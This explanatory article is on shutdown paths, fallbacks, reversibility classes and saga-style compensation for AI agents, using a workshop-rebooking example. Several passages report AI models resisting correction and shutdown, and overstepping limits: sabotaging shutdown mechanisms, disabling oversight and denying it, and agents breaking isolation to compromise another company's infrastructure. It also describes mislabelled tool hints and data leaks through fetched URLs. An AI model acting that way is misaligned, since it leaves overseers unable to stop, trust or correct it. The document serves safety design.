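# Fallbacks and shutdown paths for AI agents, and the use of a second agent as backup

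## The problem of stopping an agent halfway

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls tools to do things like search a database, send an email or make a payment, and uses each result to choose the next step. Whether a person stops the agent or it stops by itself, the stop tends to come at an inconvenient point in the work. Fallbacks and shutdown paths determine what happens to the unfinished task. A fallback is whatever acts after the agent has stopped or failed: a script, a reduced service, a person or another agent. A shutdown path is the route from a running task to a safe state, where the task can be left alone without the harm growing. A graceful stop lets the system reach a safe state before the run ends. A hard stop ends the run immediately from outside the model, whatever state the task is in.

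### What stops and what stays

An AI agent consists of a model and ordinary software, called the harness, which passes the model its information and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness makes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

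This division of labour makes an agent easier to halt. When a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a password or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model outputs. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise includes deciding when a run may stop and how it recovers from failures among the harness's jobs.

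Ending the loop does not undo what the agent has already done, though. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on someone's machine, rather than its closing message. Such a change is a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent that remains when the agent stops. Perez examines six places where someone could interrupt a running agent (the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply) and finds that stopping it at any of them leaves in place the messages sent, orders placed, payments made and records changed. Cutting the power may even make matters worse, because it can corrupt the logs that would show what happened.

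Unlike completed side effects, requests still in flight when an agent is stopped have uncertain outcomes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets the calling side cancel a request, but the cancellation may arrive after the work is complete, and the receiving side may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. The protocol also advises the receiving side not to answer a cancelled request, and the calling side to disregard any answer that arrives late. This is sensible when software no longer needs the result, but a person trying to learn whether a payment went through loses the most direct evidence.

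Some work also continues or begins after the agent has been stopped. The agent may have delegated part of the job to another agent or scheduled an action for later. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Shutting down the agent triggers that program, so the operator has to disable it first, which requires knowing that it exists.

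### The question OpenAI raised in 2023

Research on switching AI systems off is older than today's agents, but much of it concerned whether a system would resist. The problem of half-finished jobs entered the discussion in 2023 with an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues gave one section to "interruptibility", the ability to turn an agent off, which they called crude but critical. They wanted users to be able to start a graceful shutdown at any time, either for the whole agent or for one category of action, for example by revoking the agent's access to a bank account. They also recognized that it is difficult to stop an agent partway through a sequence of actions.

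They gave the example of an agent that is inviting five people to a business meeting when someone turns it off after two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three don't know about. They proposed that an agent should always construct its fallback in advance. In this case, it would launch a script beforehand to tell the two invitees that the agent has terminated and the meeting may not take place.

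This modest remedy is enough for a meeting. The script tells the two people invited that the meeting is uncertain and leaves them to resolve it, without arranging or cancelling anything itself. It needs no judgement, only a correct list of names. That list becomes outdated as soon as a third invitation goes out, so the fallback has to be updated with every step that changes something in the world. Shavit and colleagues conceded that keeping such procedures up to date would become a significant challenge as sequences of actions grew more complex.

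A second principle in the same section is that an agent should not be able to halt or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down. The section suggests that developers might make graceful shutdown on request the agent's primary goal, above its assigned task, with a possible exception when the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. Some evidence for this concern has since appeared. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. He also warns that such studies use stylised dilemmas and that nobody knows how often this happens in real use. The possibility is reason enough to design a shutdown path that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

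The original user should also be able to gracefully stop every sub-agent, meaning any agent that the first agent starts to do part of its work. Otherwise, a person who stops the scheduling assistant may leave its sub-agent sending invitations.

Shavit and colleagues wrote that in some circumstances any graceful fallback might itself require significant agentic behaviour, perhaps from a separate AI agent. For example, a script can notify two invitees but cannot negotiate with a venue. They asked whether there are principles for using a second agent as the fallback, "and where might this approach fail?", but left both questions open. The proposals in their section on interruptibility have no experiments behind them. OpenAI launched a grant programme alongside the paper, offering $10,000 to $100,000 for research on such practices, and has since closed it. Papers on handing over unfinished agent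 work, including *Do Not Restart*, appeared in 2026.

Official expectations have meanwhile grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but as Perez observes, it neither defines that state nor explains how to reach it. The agent's developers therefore have to work out what a safe state would be for each task.

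### A workshop changes venue

The following example applies throughout, and all its figures are invented. An agent has to move a 40-person workshop from venue A to venue B, which takes five steps.

| Step | Action | What the action leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the booking and the attendee list | Nothing |
| 2 | Reserves venue B | A free hold for 24 hours, which then lapses unless someone pays a deposit |
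| 3 | Cancels venue A | No booking at A; rebooking costs €600 |
| 4 | Emails the attendees | 40 people who expect venue B; a correction costs an assumed €200 |
| 5 | Pays venue B a €3,000 deposit | A firm booking at B; half the deposit is refundable |

If the day arrives and the workshop has no venue, the loss is €5,000.

A hard stop after step 1 or step 2 does no harm. The hold on B lapses the next day, the booking at A stands, and everyone turns up in the right place. The same stop after step 3 is harmful, although nothing looks wrong at first. The booking at A is gone, B is holding the room, and no attendee has heard anything. If nobody resumes the task within 24 hours, the hold lapses and the workshop has no venue. So the task is in a safe state except from the start of step 3 until B receives the deposit.

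Someone can get out of the gap by going back or going forward. If A still has the room, going back costs €600 after step 3 and €800 after step 4, when the attendees also need a correction. Going forward means paying the deposit, which the organiser meant to pay anyway. Going back after step 5 costs €2,300, because half the deposit is also lost.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a step is worse than stopping it between steps. If the agent halts during step 4 with 17 emails sent, the result is the same problem as in the five-person meeting, on a larger scale. If it halts during step 5, after the harness has sent the payment but before the venue has confirmed it, whoever takes over does not know whether B has the money. They risk paying the €3,000 twice if they send it again, and losing the room if they don't.

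### Four events that call for a fallback

Suppose the agent stops just after step 3. What ought to happen next depends a good deal on why it stopped.

The mildest case is when the user changes their mind. The agent still works, its account of events is presumably sound, and it can help to clean up. Even so, agents are not especially good at handling the change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested six models on 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a forum. About 60% of the way through each run, a message added, corrected or withdrew part of the request. When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Stronger models have appeared since. The comparison runs never received the extra message, so these figures don't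 separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the tasks.

The test was also easier than the workshop would be, because in the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, an interruption never invalidates progress already made. If the user says after step 3 that venue A was fine after all, earlier progress is invalidated and the agent has to spend €600 to comply. Work left over from the old plan can also cause problems. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Serving a Revisable World* that today's servers handle a revision by aborting the old requests and submitting new ones, but the old run's outstanding work can still affect the application unless something prevents it. In the workshop, for example, an email announcing venue B could go out a minute after the user chose A.

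A crash is different because nobody chose the moment and the agent has no last turn to clean up. If the harness crashes along with the model, anything it held only in memory is lost. Any fallback must therefore already exist somewhere else, which is why Shavit and colleagues thought that one prepared for shutdowns would also be useful when an agent crashes, for example in an internet outage. But a crash is not evidence against the plan. The user still wants the workshop at B, and the steps already taken were probably right, so continuing is a reasonable default.

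That default no longer holds if someone stopped the agent for misbehaving. Perhaps nobody asked it to cancel venue A, in which case a fallback that completes the plan would complete the damage. The agent's own account may also be unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when confronted. Whoever stops the agent may not be able to put things right either. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a security test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so it could not have asked anyone what the agents had been told to do. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

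Finally, the model may become unavailable while everything else still works. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. Global access returned on 1 July. An agent halfway through the workshop task on one of those models would have lost it for nearly three weeks. The hold on venue B lasts one day, so waiting would not have been a fallback. But the harness would still have been running, with its records and passwords, and the user would still have wanted the task done. Of the four events, this is the one where a second agent seems the most natural fallback, provided it runs on a model that is still available.

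## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The workshop task has an unsafe stretch because cancelling venue A leaves the organiser without a firm booking. To find such stretches in other tasks, a designer needs to know before the agent starts what lasting effects each of the agent's tools can have.

### Giving each tool a class

The designer takes the list of tools from the harness, since the model can call only what the harness offers. A tool whose effect depends on its arguments needs an entry for each effect, so a database tool that can read and delete records needs two. For each entry, the designer assumes the call succeeds exactly as requested (unclear outcomes are a separate problem) and works through four questions. Any entry the questions don't settle gets a default classification.

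1. Does the call change anything outside the agent? If not, it has no side effect.
2. Does making the call twice leave the same result as making it once? If so, it is idempotent. Setting the workshop's start time to 9:00 is idempotent, but ordering 40 lunches is not.
3. Can the agent put everything back exactly as it was? If so, the action is reversible.
4. Failing that, does some known further action lead to a result the user accepts, at a cost that someone can state in advance? If so, the action is open to compensation, an idea that database designers have used since the 1980s in long transactions called sagas.
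5. Everything else is irreversible, and so is any tool that nobody has classified yet.

A call with several effects belongs in the class of its worst effect. Unlike the other classes, idempotence concerns repeating an action rather than undoing it. The documentation for Nuxt, a web framework, gives the example of a delete tool that is both destructive and idempotent. Deleting a record twice does no more damage than deleting it once, but the record is still lost. The designer should therefore note idempotence alongside the tool's other class.

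Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can run functions with side effects. They also set three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may show what a record used to contain even though the agent lacks permission to restore it.

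By that standard, even the free hold on venue B is not quite reversible. The agent can release it, but the venue has seen it and may have turned another customer away. Strictly, releasing the hold is compensation at zero cost, but the hold counts as reversible below because the organiser loses nothing.

Waghmare and Sufi's own scale also has a class for actions that are hard to recover from, between those that can be compensated for and those that are irreversible. Recovery takes a person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort, as with changes to access rights. A fallback that has to work with nobody on call should treat these actions as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent act freely when the action has no effect, and act first and notify afterwards when it can restore the earlier state. For an action that can be compensated for, the agent must ask first or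 stay within an approved budget. It must ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from, and must never take an irreversible one on its own authority.

### What to declare besides the class

A class alone doesn't tell a fallback what to do. The tool's declaration also has to name the inverse action, who has the authority to perform it, what it costs and how long it remains available. For the cancellation of venue A, the declaration might look like this:

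| Entry | Cancelling venue A |
|---|---|
| Class | Open to compensation; idempotent |
| Inverse action | Rebook venue A for the same day |
| Authority | The organiser's account, if the venue agrees |
| Cost | €600 |
| Available | Until another customer takes the room |

The last entry is a problem because someone else could book the room within five minutes, and then paying the €600 would not get it back. Unless venue A promises to hold the room for a while, a cautious designer would treat the cancellation as irreversible.

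Authority is easy to get wrong, because one way to stop an agent is to revoke its passwords. An agent that has lost access to the organiser's account can't rebook the room. So the declaration should name a person or program that will still have authority after the agent is stopped.

For an action to be reversible, the harness usually has to save the current state first. Waghmare and Sufi require the harness to confirm that it has this copy before making the call. If there is no copy, the tool reverts to the class it would have without one.

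### Why a tool's own hints are not enough

Tools that use the Model Context Protocol can already publish four yes-or-no hints about whether they only read, may destroy something, are idempotent, and reach outside a closed system. If a tool publishes no hints, the harness should assume by default that it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world.

However, the hints come from whoever runs the tool, and the protocol doesn't check them. A malicious or careless supplier can label a deletion as read-only, and a harness that runs read-only calls without asking for approval will then delete the data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project therefore says that software must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

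Even hints from a trusted source contain no inverse action, authority, cost or time limit, and they can't express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their classes, and the results differed from their own draft ratings for 118 tools. Ten of the tools they rated irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. The draft ratings may be wrong too, but a designer would want to check those ten by hand.

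### How well the classes hold up

The full registry behind this comparison covers 536 tools on 20 servers. Waghmare and Sufi rated 333 of the tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. Their software applied its rules as expected in all 738 checks, but this is little evidence that the ratings are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules.

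A review of 150 tools is more informative. Sufi rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings proposed by an AI model, and matched the registry on 75. Of the 31 tools the registry classed as restorable, Sufi kept one there and moved 15 to compensation, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The review isn't an independent check, because Sufi is a co-author and was mostly approving AI suggestions, and it doesn't show which set of ratings is better. But the disagreements partly reflected different assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Designers should record these assumptions next to each tool's class, because the class can change with them.

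Waghmare and Sufi also tested some recoveries. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four variants. In another, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed a row that had been added since. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

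The trials were small and hand-picked, so they show that these recoveries can fail but not how often. In the trials where the recovery software first checked for later changes, it preserved the other person's work every time, sometimes by undoing nothing. Similarly, in the workshop example, once an attendee has bought a train ticket to venue B, a correction costs more than the organiser's €200.

### Hard cases

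Messages are the most common hard case, and the published schemes disagree about them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theory of how agents can adapt to changed instructions, says a sent email can be compensated for because the sender can send a correction. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a system that screens tool calls, treats outbound messages as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi also rate a message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

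In practice, whether a correction can undo a sent message depends on where the harm comes from. When the harm comes from people acting on the message, as with the venue announcement, a correction works if it reaches them in time. A correction doesn't help when the harm comes from people knowing something, such as a colleague's salary. Deleting a message quickly may reduce the harm, but the sender usually can't tell whether anyone has read it, so the action stays in the same class.

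A reversible deletion may become irreversible without anyone acting. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, the deletion can be undone only during that time. If someone stops the agent and then takes more than 30 days to investigate, the file is gone. The declaration needs to include the actual expiry date, and the fallback has to run before then.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action by reversibility and consequence. It classifies a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible and a wire transfer as irreversible. After the window closes, the agent can still sell the shares it bought, but nobody knows the price in advance. The sale therefore doesn't count as compensation, which requires a cost someone can state beforehand.

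Reversing a physical action doesn't always reverse its consequences. An agent that turns off a freezer can turn it back on, but after a few hours the contents will have thawed. Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to physical state as hard to recover, but turning off the freezer belongs in the next worse class once the food has spoiled.

| Action | Class | Idempotent? | Way back and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
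| Read the booking | No side effect | Yes | None needed |
| Hold venue B | Reversible | No | Release it, or let it lapse after 24 hours |
| Cancel venue A | Open to compensation | Yes | Rebook for €600 while the room is free |
| Email the attendees | Open to compensation | No | Correction for €200, before people act |
| Pay the deposit | Open to compensation | No | Refund of half; €1,500 lost |
| Replace a private file's text, with a saved copy | Reversible | Yes | Restore the copy, unless someone has since edited the file |
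| Delete a file with 30-day retention | Reversible, then irreversible | Yes | Restore by day 30 |
| Buy shares | Open to compensation, then irreversible | No | Cancel within the window |
| Wire money | Irreversible | No | None the agent can rely on |
| Email a salary list to an outsider | Irreversible | No | None |
| Turn off a freezer | Reversible, then irreversible | Yes | Turn it on before the contents thaw |

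A table that lists actions one at a time misses harm that comes from combining them. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and an agent may have permission to send data to an outside address, but reading the file and then sending its contents there is a leak. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a check that considers each request in isolation cannot catch this. The check needs the history of the session.

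Waghmare and Sufi tested such a check on records of past runs. Once an agent has read any data, their software treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action, the check would have paused that action every time. A simpler rule that pauses every write would have caught 18. The check would have caught the other 11 only because it counts fetching a web page as a way to leak data. A fetch can leak data because the web address can contain the stolen text.

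In the workshop example, letting the hold on venue B lapse is harmless unless the agent has already cancelled venue A.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's own state from the state of the world at any moment. The agent's own state is its context, which holds the instructions, tool results and conclusions it has accumulated. The harness can always roll this back by deleting everything after a certain point. The state of the world includes every change the agent has made outside itself, and how much of it can be rolled back depends on the classes of the actions taken.

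Rolling back only the agent's own state is dangerous. If the harness deletes the agent's context from step 3 onward, the agent has no record of cancelling venue A, but the cancellation stands.

Even an agent's own state is harder to restore when the agent has long-term memory, because an error may have spread into summaries and later decisions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27 expose any mechanism for rolling back the decisions it affected, and none reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues describe their figures as scoping estimates, not a census, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the small number is unlikely to come from looking in the wrong places.

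Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure of how easily an agent can change course in a given task, which they call the reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

They call tools that change nothing "idempotent", a narrower meaning than the one above. In the workshop, reading changes nothing, the hold is reversible, and cancelling, emailing and paying can only be compensated for. With one tool per step, the ratio is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If the hold counts as compensation, the ratio falls to 0.2.

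The ratio is easy to calculate before a run, but it is based on tools rather than actions. Adding three search tools to the workshop raises it from 0.4 to 0.625 without making any of the emails easier to take back. Zhai and colleagues derive from the ratio, ρ, that a run of n actions will contain at least (1 − ρ) × n with unavoidable losses if the user changes course. This gives three out of five for the workshop, which is correct because the agent uses each tool once. The formula would be wrong for an agent that searched 50 times and paid once. The ratio also leaves out the order and size of the actions, so it can't show that steps 3 to 5 are the dangerous ones.

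The tests used simulated tasks, including planning an event, in which a message contradicted something the agent had already done. A separate copy of the agents' model graded the results from 1 to 5. In 1,008 runs, agents that undid only the work from the earliest conflict onward scored 3.07, against 3.17 for agents that undid everything and started again. The first group discarded fewer than one completed action per run on average, and the second more than eleven. Scores were lower on tasks with a low ratio, as the theory predicts. But they were also lower on those tasks for agents that had the changed instructions from the start and had nothing to undo, so the low-ratio tasks were probably harder in other ways too.

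### Blocking calls that score too low

Once every tool is classified, a harness could refuse any call that is too hard to undo, and Kang and colleagues built POLAR to do this. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be undone, using a scale from an exact inverse to an effect that has left the system. Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches these descriptions for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the person's confidence in the description. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where loss is a weight for what the action fails to recover. Irreversible effects score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

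Kang and colleagues tested this with six small and mid-sized models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the average task score improved in only 8 combinations. For the airline, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. For the shop, five of the six models got worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

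Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. One variant of the software accepted only exact inverses as ways to undo an action. The airline's tools have none, so this variant refused almost every change, yet its gain of 0.087 was about the same as the full system's 0.080. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody independently checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have done damage.

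Asking a person instead of blocking also interrupts harmless work. Of the 770 harmless tasks that had succeeded in the recorded runs Waghmare and Sufi examined, only 119 would have finished under their policy without a request for approval.

A gate that judges calls one at a time can also create the kind of problem it is meant to prevent. Suppose the describer is 95% confident in the workshop's entries and gives the cancellation of venue A a loss weight of 0.10. The cancellation scores 0.855, and POLAR allows it. The email to the attendees scores 0, and the deposit, half of which would be lost, scores 0.475, so POLAR blocks both. The agent has given up venue A and cannot secure venue B before the hold lapses. To avoid this, the gate would have to check the remaining steps before letting the agent cancel anything.

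## Preparing a way back before each step

An agent that cancels venue A before securing venue B cannot stop safely in between. The harness can prevent this by preparing a way back before each step, so that whoever handles a stop already has a list of actions that lead to an acceptable result. The usual method is the saga, which comes from database research and needs some changes to suit agents.

### How a saga works

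If any part of a traditional database transaction fails, the database restores its earlier state, and nobody else sees the half-finished work. Databases often achieve this by locking the affected records until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everyone else who needs those records. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long task into short transactions that each take effect as soon as they finish. They called the sequence a saga and paired every transaction with a compensating transaction to undo its effects.

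Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, a system that applies sagas to AI agents, write the full sequence as:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

Each T is a transaction, and the C with the same number is its compensation. If T₅ fails, it leaves no changes behind, and the system runs C₄, C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order. If every transaction succeeds, no compensation runs.

The workshop's five steps are T₁ to T₅. If venue B rejects the deposit in step 5, the saga sends the attendees a correction, rebooks venue A and releases the hold on venue B, at a cost of €800. Step 1 only reads, so it needs no compensation. The saga works backwards so that it keeps the hold on B until A has taken the booking back. If it released B first and A had already let the room to someone else, the organiser would lose both venues.

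### What a saga does not guarantee

Undoing steps in reverse order can still go wrong. In the example, the saga sends 40 people to venue A before confirming that A has a room. A better order is to rebook A, send the correction, and then release B. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also treats reverse order as insufficient. Under its rules, a system may not compensate for a step while a later effect that depends on it exists or may still arrive. The hold on B therefore has to stay for as long as the attendees expect to meet there.

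Zhu and colleagues also stress that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. It can time out, leaving the same doubt as the original action about whether it took effect. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for existing agent software that undoes actions one by one from a log. If one compensation fails, the published procedure stops and reports an error to the user, and any actions it hasn't reached stay in place. A person then has to finish undoing the actions, so the report needs to list what remains.

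A saga also doesn't hide unfinished work. Another customer can take the room at A before the saga rebooks it, and other agents can build on intermediate results. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a proposal for making agents' work reversible, warns that aborting one agent must not undo what another has done. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the software uses the graph to notify the steps that relied on it. This works for software inside the system, but not for people outside it, such as an attendee who has bought a train ticket.

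Sagas also rely on a failed transaction having no effect, but tool calls often fail partway through. If "email the attendees" is one call, it can fail after sending 17 emails, and a saga that treats the whole call as failed will not correct them. The designer can avoid this by making each email a separate step with its own compensation.

### Keeping a journal

Whoever runs the compensations needs to know what the agent did. The harness can keep a journal for this purpose by following the same procedure for every call that changes something:

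1. Before making the call, the harness gives the action an identifier. It writes down the intended action, the compensation and the time by which the compensation has to run, and marks the entry as pending.
2. It checks that it has saved the entry, along with any copy of the earlier state that the compensation requires.
3. It makes the call and passes on the identifier if the outside system accepts one.
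4. It stores the receipt and marks the entry as complete, or as failed if the outside system has confirmed that nothing happened.

Writing the journal entry before paying the deposit matters if the harness crashes during the payment. The organiser can then see a pending payment of €3,000 and ask venue B about it. If the harness wrote its entries afterwards, it could pay the deposit and crash before recording it.

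Many compensations can't be written in full until the receipt arrives. For instance, an agent can't cancel a flight without the confirmation number, which the airline issues only with the booking. The entry therefore starts as a template, and the harness fills it in from the receipt. Chang and Geng also save cancellation deadlines, prices and the links between bookings, because a traveller whose flight is late may need a different hotel as well as a refund. *Tracking State Footprints* adds a single identifier for the whole task, which every system the agent touches would store. Someone could then find all the task's changes, even in systems that keep separate logs.

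The agent should not be able to alter the journal, because its own report of events may be unreliable after misbehaviour. Tallam assigns record-keeping to the layer that approves actions, and makes later changes to the records detectable. A coding agent with access to a whole computer could still delete a journal stored there, so the journal should be kept on another machine or under a user account that the agent can't use. Chang and Geng log the model's reasoning alongside its actions. The reasoning can help someone understand a plan, but it isn't evidence that an action took place.

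### Holding back what can't be undone

Compensation doesn't work for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, so the harness has to hold the action until everything it depends on has succeeded.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation. The paper's software makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the unsent email.

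Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by making tasks fail in five ways, including tool failures and timeouts, with 100 trials of each. The email should not have gone out in any of the 500 trials. A conventional saga sent it in 400, because it could act only after the email had left. Restoring a checkpoint and trying again sent it in 200. Atomix sent none, and neither did two older methods that they had set up to hold emails, so the benefit comes from holding the email rather than from anything specific to Atomix. In a companion test, all the methods delivered all 500 valid emails. Atomix's protection depends on the email being classified correctly, however. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

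Holding an action also works only if the agent can continue without its result. For example, an agent that needs a price from a venue can't hold the email asking for it. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore suggest grouping only actions that must succeed or fail together, usually one phase of the work rather than the entire task.

The harness also cannot release two held actions as a single event. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, the task is left half complete. Only the outside systems could prevent this, by supporting a joint commitment. When it happens, Atomix stops and records which action went out. A designer can reduce the problem a little by releasing held actions in an order that leaves an acceptable situation after each one.

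### Who writes and runs the compensations

In SagaLLM, a model identifies the compensations while planning the task and writes the code that runs them. RAC runs them with ordinary code that reads a log. A developer or tool supplier can declare them beforehand, but if nobody has, a model looks for them.

*STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, and one of them undoes changes. Its rules require that a failed repair can be rolled back to a safe state. Cordon, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), doesn't need to reverse changes to local files, because the agent works on a private copy. Its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. If the whole task passes a set of checks, the software applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

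| System | Who prepares the way back | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A model, while planning | Code generated by a model |
| STRATUS | The system's designers, through rules on what a repair may do | An undo agent |
| RAC | A developer or tool supplier, or else a model | Ordinary code, from a log |
| Atomix | A developer, for each tool | Ordinary code in the harness |
| Cordon | The harness, by working on a copy | Ordinary code that discards the copy |

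Perera and colleagues argue that recovery shouldn't depend on a model's reasoning. The case studies in *SagaLLM* illustrate the concern. In March 2025, Chang and Geng asked models to plan a family's Thanksgiving dinner, then delayed one person's flight by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour-long drive, cut the time for side dishes and moved dinner past its deadline, although the instructions ruled out all four. GPT-o1 kept to the constraints but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned. These tests concern planning, though, and the models are now old.

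Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent with instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM. They had to modify SagaLLM's published code because it failed when they ran it. On customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the business. The plain agent succeeded in 82% of cases for an airline, 90% for a shop and 45% for a telecoms company. Handing the customer to a person without leaving side effects also counted as success.

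The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. They ran each task three times per system, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of successes with each model, in that order.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
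| A machine breaks down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but these results are weak evidence about compensation. The flight task is the only one of the three that requires undoing completed work, and with the stronger model every system failed it every time. On the permanent breakdown, the plain agent did as well as RAC when both used the stronger model. Three runs are also too few to tell a real difference from luck. For an easier scheduling task, the paper reports three successes out of three for RAC in one table and one out of three in another.

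The tests provide even less evidence about who should write the compensations. In most of them, RAC itself relied on a model to find the compensations. Perera and colleagues repeated seven tasks with compensations that a person had declared, and RAC succeeded in every run with either kind. They report no such comparison for the flight task, where a wrong compensation would have mattered most.

Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models benefit from outside help with recovery. They gave two locally run models tasks in which some actions had unclear outcomes. With evidence alone, the models reached a verified completion in 9 of 58 trials. That rose to 30 when conventional planning software also recommended the next action. The same safety check screened every action in both conditions, so the advice improved completion but not safety. The planner also knew every way the simulated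 services could behave, which a designer of a real system wouldn't know.

The evaluations of the other three systems mostly test different things. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 handled 30 shop tasks. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, statistically tied with restoring a checkpoint at 53%, while a saga finished 7%. Atomix combines compensation with retries and protection against duplicates, so its lead over the saga can't be attributed to better compensations. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the methods they compared with Atomix.

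Cordon stopped all 45 of its authors' risky test tasks before they did harm, while existing defences stopped 14. It also restored a damaged set of files well enough for work to resume in all 15 separate trials. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, did so in 0 to 12 of them, depending on the command. The file trials did not use a model, and Chen and colleagues did not test compensation for messages already sent. STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many simulated faults as earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, grades that evidence two levels below reports from systems in production.

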